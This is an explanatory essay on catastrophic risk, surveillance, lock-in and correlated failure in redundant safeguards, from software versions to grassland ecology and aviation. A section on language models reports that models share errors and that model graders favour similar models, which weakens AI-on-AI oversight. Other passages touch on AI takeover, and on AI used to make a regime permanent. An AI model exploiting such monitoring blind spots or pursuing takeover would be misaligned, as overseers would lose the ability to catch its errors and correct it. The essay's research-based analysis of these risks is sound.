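Secrecy would fail first, because Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and scientists elsewhere would make the same discovery anyway. Governments could not confiscate all the metal, glass and batteries either. Threats of punishment would deter most people, but not those who would destroy a city no matter what happened to them, a group that Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. In a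 world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000, and a few hundred of them could ruin civilization by destroying one city each.

Even if survivors rebuilt, they would remember how to make the bomb or rediscover it, and the danger would return as soon as they had glass and electricity again. Trial and error works when people learn from one failure how to avoid the next, but the first explosion would mainly show potential attackers that the method works.

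Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy everything. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

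That threshold is well short of existential catastrophe. Humanity could probably rebuild after losing 15 percent of its people, so the hypothesis could be true without making extinction likely. But the hypothesis is still a serious problem for the resilience view, because a society that relied on recovery would be accepting more than a billion deaths, possibly repeatedly.

Easy bombs are only one kind of vulnerability. Powerful states might acquire a technology that rewards whoever attacks first. Millions of people might each gain a little from doing something that is ruinous when they all do it, as would happen if global warming raised temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees. Or a technology might carry a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated scientists miss, as the designers of Castle Bravo missed the effect of the lithium.

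Bostrom then considers how to make such a world stable. He thinks that halting all invention is unrealistic and would deprive humanity of its future. He also expects little benefit from reducing the "apocalyptic residual", the people with destructive motives. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if devastation takes more than half the original number but no more than all of them, which has a probability of about 8 percent.

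This leaves preventive policing, to stop individuals, and strong global governance, to stop states from attacking each other or refusing to cooperate. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers watch anything suspicious and send help or police. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output.

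### Objections to the hypothesis

The thought experiment can show only that a black ball is conceivable, and nobody knows whether the urn contains one. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

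Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, is more worried. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he asks whether people will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. He thinks they probably will, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. He doesn't argue for this in detail because he thinks doing so would mean teaching readers a whole culture and take far more space than the rest of the essay. He suspects that people disagree about it because experts in different fields acquire different intuitions. Economists, for instance, may have a much weaker sense than physicists or chemists of how much power is hidden in ordinary matter. The closest example he gives is mousepox, which researchers accidentally made lethal. Scientists later produced a strain that killed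 even vaccinated mice.

Nielsen adds that a ball's colour depends partly on the society that draws it. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. A missile shield is much more useful if it is in place before the missiles are. Building resilience early enough can therefore turn a black ball grey. But some recipes might defeat every defence. If there were a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. Nielsen finds that example implausible, but he takes self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings more seriously.

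Bostrom accepts part of this point. He recommends differential technological development, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the defences come first. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, wants to align a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with this goal. This approach needs much less central control than the Panopticon, but it needs a way to recognize a dangerous technology before anyone develops it. Bostrom concedes that this makes no sense in his original urn, where nobody knows a ball's colour before drawing it. The approach also doesn't help in the long run if destruction remains easier than defence even with the best technology.

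Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls Bostrom's paper probably her least favourite on existential risk. In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she grants that humanity is probably doomed if pure black balls exist. But she thinks many dangers are dark grey and depend on how society works. In her view, people who treat them all as black overlook how bad their solutions would be in a world without black balls. The Panopticon would expose everyone to abuse from the day it began, even if nobody ever invented an easy bomb. Bostrom deliberately leaves such costs out of his paper and warns readers not to infer that they are small.

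The Panopticon's surveillance is also least likely to work against weapons that leave a society no room to recover, because it must then be almost perfect. Suppose 8,000 people are each willing to release a disease that could kill billions, and a single success is enough. For the police to have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, each attacker's chance of getting through could be no more than about one in 800,000. If devastation instead took 400 separate attacks, the police could miss nearly one attacker in 20 and still prevent it.

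Surveillance cannot restrain the state that runs it. Bostrom says that control within borders does not stop a state that has a reason to strike first, so he also calls for global governance. But a world government with the same surveillance would have no rival to restrain it.

### One centre of power or several

Having several independent powers can protect humanity from a single lasting mistake, because some powers may avoid the mistake and the others can copy them. But these powers can also push each other into risks that none of them wants. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they concluded correctly that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 percent chance of destroying all life and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have waited if they had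 no rival, but they might have gone ahead if they thought Nazi Germany might be building its own bomb.

The Cold War is ambiguous evidence about having two centres of power. Neither side attacked, but Bostrom attributes much of the stability to technology. By the mid-1960s both sides had weapons likely to survive a first strike, and submarines were especially important because an attacker could not find them all. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a strong reason to strike first, and the same two powers with the same motives would have been far more dangerous to the world.

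A single centre avoids this kind of race, but its errors apply everywhere. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the trade-off with an invented example in which small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in less cultural and moral diversity and more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time.

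If the future without a world government is worth 100, its expected value is 99, because there is a 1 percent chance of losing it. With the government, it is worth 95 for certain. Maxipok recommends the government, since it considers only the chance of catastrophe, yet the government is the worse choice. The paper separates the two effects with the formula

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

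where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it, x is the proposed action and b is the baseline without it. The first term is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5.

The result depends on the danger being temporary. If the same 1 percent risk returned every century, the chance of surviving would fall below 95 percent during the sixth century and keep falling. A world government that kept the risk at zero would then be the better choice for a long future. The result also depends on the government being permanent. Suppose it becomes permanent with probability L, and otherwise dissolves once the danger has passed and does no lasting harm. The expected loss is then 5L, which is less than the gain of 1 if L is below 20 percent.

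MacAskill has proposed a way to lower that probability. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, he recommends that any major new institution, such as one that governs superintelligent AI, should expire unless people reauthorize it. He would also like many countries to share control, and one of his models is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. But an institution with overwhelming military or technological power could ignore its expiry date, which would make the date useless. And if the weapons still exist when the government is due to expire, letting it lapse would bring back the danger that led people to create it, so each vote on renewal would take place under that threat.

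### Dynamism and stasis

Toner applies to this choice a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, between dynamism, which is constant creation, discovery and competition, and stasis, which is a regulated, engineered world that values stability and control. *Progress and Its Enemies* explains that stasis allows growth, but only through a known and predictable process. A sustainable trajectory could therefore be a form of stasis if experts chose it and kept everyone on it.

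Toner finds stasist habits in parts of the AI safety community. One is assuming that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and perhaps ideally only one. Another is asking people for their "theory of victory", which usually involves a single project succeeding and leaves what happens afterward to be worked out later. She would rather judge AI by whether it threatens a dynamic future. By that standard, an AI takeover would be a disaster even if the machines ran a lively, inventive economy, because her idea of dynamism includes human agency. Preventing a takeover by massively concentrating power would also be a failure.

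This makes it easier to see what a safety measure might destroy, but it doesn't show how to stop the small group with the germ. Toner acknowledges that she has few solutions. Postrel's rules for a dynamic society include protecting criticism and competition and letting people act on their own knowledge. They suit dangers that people can notice and correct. Toner accepts that society needs some prevention against dangers that allow no second attempt. For instance, she supports some friction before developers openly release frontier models, as a narrow exception.

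### How an arrangement becomes permanent

Most tyrannies have ended because rulers died, successors disagreed or rivals overthrew them. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that artificial general intelligence could remove these weaknesses. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals had not drifted. A ruler without such a system could use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and then obtain the AI that made the regime permanent.

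Lock-in could happen even with several powers. The paper also describes how it could result from settling space. Distance may make a star system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker, so whoever settled each system first might keep it indefinitely. The universe would contain many different societies, but the people in each could be stuck with its founders' values. This diversity would reduce the chance that a single error ruined everything, but it would not give the victims of an error a way out.

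According to the paper, lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. This judgment has no track record, since nobody has observed a society that could enforce its rules forever. The paper argues that copies and backups would remove some familiar reasons why regimes fall. A regime might still fail because its founders wrote bad rules, or because their AI did not do what they intended.

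Lock-in might also happen without anyone choosing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system seized power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions will depend less on people, and competition will penalize any that slow down to keep humans in charge. Each step may look sensible and may be easy to reverse on its own. The process resembles Bostrom's severe global warming scenario, in which many small actions, each taken for a reason, add up to a disaster.

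This is a different problem from the Panopticon, and surveillance would not detect it. It also complicates the idea of keeping options open, because citizens might keep the legal right to change course after losing the influence they need to exercise it, just as the imaginary hospitals were free to stop using AI schedulers but no longer had the staff to manage without them.

### When survival is worth its option value

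One argument for putting survival first is that extinction closes every option, whereas survivors can still correct their mistakes. This applies the reasoning behind quasi-option value to the whole future. But the formula for quasi-option value assumes that whoever chooses later will pick the better option. A landowner has every reason to do this with her own land, but it is a much stronger assumption to make about everyone who might hold power over the next million years.

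Suppose that survival leads either to a good future worth 100 or to one full of suffering worth −100, while extinction counts as zero. If later decision-makers choose the good future with probability w, survival has a positive expected value only when w is above 50 percent. If the bad future is worth −1,000 instead, w has to be above about 91 percent. These figures cover only the distant future, and extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough to prevent it.

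An optimist can argue that later people will choose well because they will be rich. On this view, people's selfish wants run out as they grow wealthier but their wish to do good does not, so even a weak moral motive would eventually direct most of their spending. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that some selfish wants never run out, such as the wish to live as long as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand has no limit either. Others may sincerely pursue a mistaken morality, for example by filling the universe with temples to their god.

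Greater knowledge may not help, because an immortal dictator could discover what is good and not care. A dictator who feared that moral arguments would change his mind could arrange never to hear them, or commit his resources in advance so that changing his mind later made no difference. In either case, the option to choose well would exist, but the only person able to use it would refuse.

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations may converge on something close to the best possible course, which would be a reason for more confidence. If he is right, futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, and maxipok is a good rule because almost nothing matters except which kind humanity gets. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this two-way division of futures Dichotomy and rejects it. Its most persuasive objection is that different groups may divide the future's resources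 between them. If one group used its share superbly and the others wasted theirs, the future's value would fall between the two extremes and depend on the size of that group's share. People could then improve the future without changing the chance of catastrophe.

Those who reject Dichotomy still have reason to prevent extinction, but they also need to consider who will make the later choices. Forethought's description of viatopia therefore includes the ability and motivation to reflect on one's values, and public debate in which better arguments win over time. Whoever sets up these institutions will have to decide what counts as a better argument, so they will influence the future they meant to leave open. They can limit that influence by letting people revise the procedures later.

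Some options are not worth preserving. A society gains nothing by leaving any small group able to release a disease that kills billions. If Nielsen's undefendable recipes exist, people may have to permanently close off the research that leads to them. That would be a deliberate lock-in, based on what people now judge to be black inventions. If they are wrong, they lose whatever the research would have given them, and they may never find out, because checking would mean doing the research.

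## What experiments show about diversity and joint failure

Several safeguards, or several centres of power, protect people only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a bank screens payments with two fraud detectors, each of which misses 1 fraudulent payment in 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss only 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of forged invoice that fools both, that cause alone lets through 1 in 1,000. The remaining misses coincide by chance about once in 12,000, so both detectors miss about 1 in 925, nearly 11 times as many as if all their misses were independent.

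This is a common-cause failure. A third detector with the same weakness would reduce the joint rate only to about 1 in 1,000, whereas training one of the original two to recognize the forged invoices would reduce it to about 1 in 11,000. The three-layer model of extinction risk had a similar problem when one crisis could disable every layer. This arithmetic does not show how many misses have a shared cause, so the bank needs experiments to find out.

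### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people separately write programs to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and accepts the majority's answer. With only two versions, it can treat any disagreement as a warning. The Airbus A310 had two programs for the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. Some supporters thought voting would make cheap, less reliable programs good enough, because they assumed that people who worked separately would make unrelated mistakes.

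In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

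The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In two of these tests, eight programs failed at once.

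Programs written at different universities still failed together. One from Virginia and one from Irvine did so 325 times, though chance alone would have produced only about two joint failures, given their individual failure rates. Several mistakes came from the mathematics of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points and seeing whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

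In the published figures, a single program failed on average in about 700 of the million tests. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two would have failed together in about 37 tests, compared with about one if failures were independent. Voting among three programs would therefore have prevented at least 95 percent of failures, but it would have been far less reliable than the usual calculation predicted.

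Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them made several of the same mistakes as others. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

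Engineers cannot avoid the problem by testing each version and multiplying the failure rates, because multiplying them assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Testing the two programs together would take impractically long, just as testing a single program to that standard would.

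### Why hard cases defeat many programmers

People can make the same mistakes without communicating because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what this does to redundancy. Their idea can be stated in terms of an input's difficulty d, the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. If two people write their versions separately, then

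P(both fail) = (average of d)² + variance of d

where the average and variance are over all the inputs the programs may receive. The first term is what independence would predict. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failure more common.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each version has a 50 percent chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on the rest. One version then fails on 1 input in 200. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 1 in 40,000, but they do so on 1 in 400. The second version only halves the failure rate even though the two programmers never influenced each other, so forbidding the students to talk could not have prevented this.

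If the versions use different methods, they may find different inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the theory to this case. An input now has a difficulty for each method, and

P(both fail) = (average of d for method A) × (average of d for method B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Two versions written by different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which is impossible for two versions written by the same method. In the example, the two versions would never fail together if the 1 percent of inputs that are hard for one method did not overlap with the 1 percent that are hard for the other.

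A small overlap removes much of this advantage. If a tenth of the hard inputs were hard for both methods, the two versions would fail together on 1 input in 4,000. That is a tenth of the rate from using one method twice, but ten times the rate if the methods failed independently. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, found that the same reasoning applies to hardware whose chance of failure depends on its environment. Two identical pumps that overheat on hot days will often fail on the same day, whereas a pump that overheats and one that freezes will not.

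Making each version more reliable can also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in debugging. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests could make versions more alike by catching unusual slips but leaving the misconceptions that people share. Each program would then fail less often, but a larger proportion of the failures would happen together.

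### Ten years of grassland at Cedar Creek

Ecologists have tested diversity on a much larger scale. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) reports results from 168 plots at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, each nine metres square. The researchers randomly assigned each plot 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, chosen at random from 18 perennial plants. They sowed the plots in 1994 and 1995, weeded out other species, and measured the growth above ground every year from 1996 to 2005. Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over the decade.

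Stability here means a plot's average growth divided by its standard deviation from year to year. Total growth was about 70 percent more stable in the plots with 16 species than in those with one, but the individual species were less stable in the more diverse plots.

Both results can follow from averaging. When many species contribute to the total, a bad year for one may be an ordinary or good year for another. Tilman and colleagues found that the variance of a species' growth was proportional to its average growth raised to the power of 1.6. Suppose 16 species divide the same total growth equally and fluctuate independently. Under that relationship, the total would be about 2.3 times as stable as with a single species, while each of the 16 would be about 43 percent less stable than that species. The real species were not equally abundant or perfectly independent, so the calculation only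 illustrates the mechanism.

From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species also had 180 percent more growth than plots with one, which raised their average growth relative to its fluctuations. Tilman and colleagues found no evidence of a further effect that some ecologists had expected, in which competitors increasingly take each other's place as diversity rises.

This is some of the best experimental support for Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, the idea that a whole can be stable because its parts sometimes fail. It also shows that the harm falls on whoever depends on the part that fails. A farmer who only needs enough hay can ignore which species produced it. But if one of a city's 16 hospitals closes, a patient who was in the middle of an operation there is not helped by the city's overall level of care staying steady.

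The number of species is only a rough guide to stability. *Land use imperils plant and animal community stability through changes in asynchrony* followed 2,671 plant and animal species at 300 sites in three regions. Differences in stability between sites depended much more on whether species fluctuated at different times than on diversity alone. Having sixteen species gives no protection against drought if they all die in the same one. The study observed existing sites instead of assigning species to plots, so it is weaker evidence of cause than Cedar Creek, but it covers many more kinds of organisms.

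### Why May's result is compatible with Cedar Creek

Robert May's 1972 result, which Holling cited against the idea that diversity guarantees stability, seems to contradict the grassland experiment. May considered n populations, each of which would return to equilibrium by itself after a small disturbance. He then added random interactions between them, with C as the probability that one population affects another and s as the typical strength of an effect. If n is large, the system is almost certainly stable when

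s < 1/√(nC)

and almost certainly unstable when s is larger than this. With 100 species and a 10 percent chance of interaction, the limit on s is about 0.32. With 1,000 species and the same chance of interaction, it falls to 0.1. Adding species therefore makes the system unstable unless the interactions become weaker or rarer.

May asked whether every population would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance, while Tilman and colleagues asked how much total growth varied from year to year. The total can stay steady while the populations that make it up rise and fall. At Cedar Creek, individual species were less stable in diverse plots, as May's result would suggest, although averaging can also explain this. Tilman had already shown, in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, that a model of competing species predicts both steadier total growth and less stable individual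 species as diversity increases.

May also assumed that species interact at random, which real ones do not. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012) extends his mathematics to specific types of interaction and finds that predator-prey relationships are stabilizing, while competition and mutual benefit are destabilizing. The arrangement of interactions also matters. Almost none of May's 12-species systems were stable when each pair of species had a 15 percent chance of interacting. When he divided the species into three separate blocks of four, with a 45 percent chance of interaction between each pair within a block, 35 percent of the systems were stable. Similarly, an engineer might make a network more stable by isolating its parts from each other than by adding more parts.

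### Shared errors among AI models

N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems because writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Companies can also use several language models to check each other's work. Either approach raises the question of whether the models make mistakes independently, which Knight and Leveson asked about students.

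*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average pair's wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

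Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. Two people who don't know the capital of Australia are likely to say Sydney, even if neither learned it from the other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, so more accurate models may tend to choose them. Their figures therefore don't prove that the models share an internal flaw. But the cause hardly matters to someone who relies on a vote, because two models that answer "Sydney" will outvote one that correctly answers "Canberra".

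The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong together, because it covers only questions that both got wrong. Two models might almost never fail together but always agree when they do. Calculating the risk of an undetected error requires both figures, just as the bank needed the total number of frauds that both detectors missed.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed on more errors. More accurate models did so too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure, which adjusts for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. It is

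κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A κ of zero means that two models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracies would, and a κ of one means complete agreement. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of ten-option questions correctly. By chance they would give the same answer about 81 percent of the time, so if they agree 90 percent of the time, κ is about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

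Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. The researchers did not establish its cause.

When nine models marked the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model got 51 percent. A developer who uses one model to supervise another may therefore miss mistakes that both tend to make.

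Both studies tested models far less capable than those of late 2026, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The results are good evidence that using several models does not guarantee independent errors, but much weaker evidence about how often today's models would fail together on long tasks, such as writing software or detecting an attack.

### What a count of models or suppliers shows

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how much a simple count can overstate diversity. They had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. By this measure, the 20 firms were about as diverse as five or six independent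 ones.

Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case every firm was right to reject them. Choosing more diverse models can also mean accepting less accurate ones. In a version where each firm could hire one person, the firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which were more alike than randomly chosen ones but also more accurate. A company choosing safeguards faces the same tradeoff. Two fraud detectors that each miss half of all fraud will together miss 25 percent if their misses are independent, while a single good one might miss 1 percent.

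Counting suppliers is still somewhat informative. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40 percent of the time, so changing supplier would remove only part of the overlap. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

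Using several suppliers can protect a customer if one goes bankrupt or its computers fail, even if the suppliers' models make identical mistakes. But the suppliers may all depend on the same third-party component, as many companies discovered in the CrowdStrike outage. A useful count of independent protections would therefore specify the failure. A hospital with three suppliers of AI software, two data centres and one electricity supply would have three, two or one independent sources of protection, depending on which of these fails.

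Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests pairing methods that tend to fail on different cases. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to recommend drug doses. A second model checking the doses may misread an ambiguous note in the same way as the first. A simple program with a table of maximum doses does not depend on reading the note, so it will block any dose above the limit. The program is much less capable than either model and would miss a dangerous dose below the limit. The hospital could compare the two checks by recording how often each one misses the first model's errors.

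### How far the results apply to societies

The experiments support the claim that systems developed separately do not necessarily fail independently, but they cannot be used to estimate how often systems across a whole society would fail together. Knight and Leveson's students worked alone, while companies hire each other's staff, copy successful products and buy the same equipment. This could make joint failures more common than in the experiment. But companies can also repair their systems after a failure, which the students could not do during the million tests.

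Random tests are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Two or more of the 27 programs failed together in only about one test in 800, so someone who relied on them in ordinary use would rarely see a joint failure. But an attacker who found an input that caused one could use it repeatedly. Security against such attacks depends on how hard it is to find an input that defeats every safeguard, and the failure rate on random inputs does not measure that.

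The value of independence also depends on how many failures are needed to cause harm. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous AI system. If a catastrophe required all ten to release one, independence would make it extraordinarily unlikely. But if one release is enough, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.6 percent when the companies fail independently and 1 percent when they always fail together. Diverse defences against a dangerous system can therefore make people safer, while adding independent developers who could each release one may make them less safe.

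## What accident records of older technologies show

Some industries have run dangerous technologies long enough to have an accident record, which is useful because experiments cannot show how often a whole industry's safeguards fail together. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how good such a record can be.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, about which he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). A relief valve stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it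 to mean that the valve was shut. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, explains the two properties that he thought make a system prone to what he called normal accidents. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means there is no slack, so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a class can wait a week if the lecturer falls ill. Perrow called these accidents normal because he thought they were inevitable in such systems, not because he expected them to be frequent.

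Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini replied in 1991 by studying three organizations under pressure never to fail: American air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity grid that included a nuclear plant. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, all three ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology far more reliably than organization theory predicted. Researchers now call them high-reliability organizations. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck, for instance, may call off a landing.

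It is hard to say what evidence would settle this dispute. Both accidents and long periods without them fit Perrow's theory, because he never said how often to expect accidents. La Porte and Consolini studied organizations that already worked well, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Air traffic controllers also keep planes miles apart. This slack loosens the coupling, which Perrow's theory predicts would help, and it may explain part of their good record.

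In *Organization Studies*, Carroll, Leveson and others argued that the two schools were not addressing each other's arguments, partly because neither had separated reliability from safety. In the hypothetical office building, for example, the fire alarm and the locks were reliable, but the building was not safe. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson studies the same features as Perrow but is more confident that engineers can control them.

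### Resilience engineering

Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others founded resilience engineering on the idea that people keep complex systems safe by adapting. Hollnagel distinguishes the older approach, Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, from his alternative, Safety-II, which aims for as many as possible to go right. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues describe the same contrast as one between centralized control and guided adaptability.

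Suppose nurses on a ward often improvise because a standard syringe is out of stock, and one day a nurse gives a wrong dose. A Safety-I manager would investigate that day and perhaps write a stricter rule. A Safety-II manager would also study the hundreds of days when improvising worked, since a stricter rule might stop the nurses from coping with the next shortage. *Safe by design* adds that investigators tend to notice such adaptations only when they contribute to an accident. Leveson, who expects the design itself to control hazards, thinks it is dangerous to depend on improvising.

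Leveson also objects to Hollnagel's account of past safety practice, saying that what he calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. He describes it as mostly analysing accidents after they happen, but she says the main emphasis in every industry has always been on preventing losses. *It Ain’t What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, a commentary on patient safety, makes a similar complaint and cites a British report from 2000 that already recommended both a systems approach and resilience.

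If they are right, resilience engineers have renamed part of an existing practice and given it more emphasis. Hollnagel does not want to abandon the rest of that practice. The Flight Safety Foundation's review of his book credits Safety-I with huge reductions in risk and quotes him calling the two approaches complementary.

Researchers have done little to establish whether the new methods reduce harm. In *Resilient Health Care*, a systematic review, Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020) set out to find how researchers define and study resilience in health care and which factors develop it. They did not aim to measure whether patients came to less harm. Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model*, called progress in applying the ideas slow and planned a study to test only whether using them was feasible.

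*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, a systematic review from 2025, reports that between 3 and 16 percent of hospital patients are harmed by their care, and that the figure seems to have stopped improving. This counts against existing methods and is a good reason to try something new, but it does not show that the alternative works. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, is much harsher about the whole movement, but he works for a safety consultancy and may have a commercial interest in the older approach.

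### Commercial aviation

A passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on it. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, 39 times lower. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports these figures from research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. The risk has roughly halved every decade. In the late 1990s the American regulator aimed to cut the death rate on scheduled flights by 80 percent by 2007. According to slides from a talk by Barnett (2015), the risk per flight in 2007–15 was 95 percent lower than in 1994–96.

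Airline safety is still improving, though results vary from year to year. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in 2016–25 than in the previous decade. For 2025, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 38.7 million flights. Both the accident and death counts were above their five-year averages.

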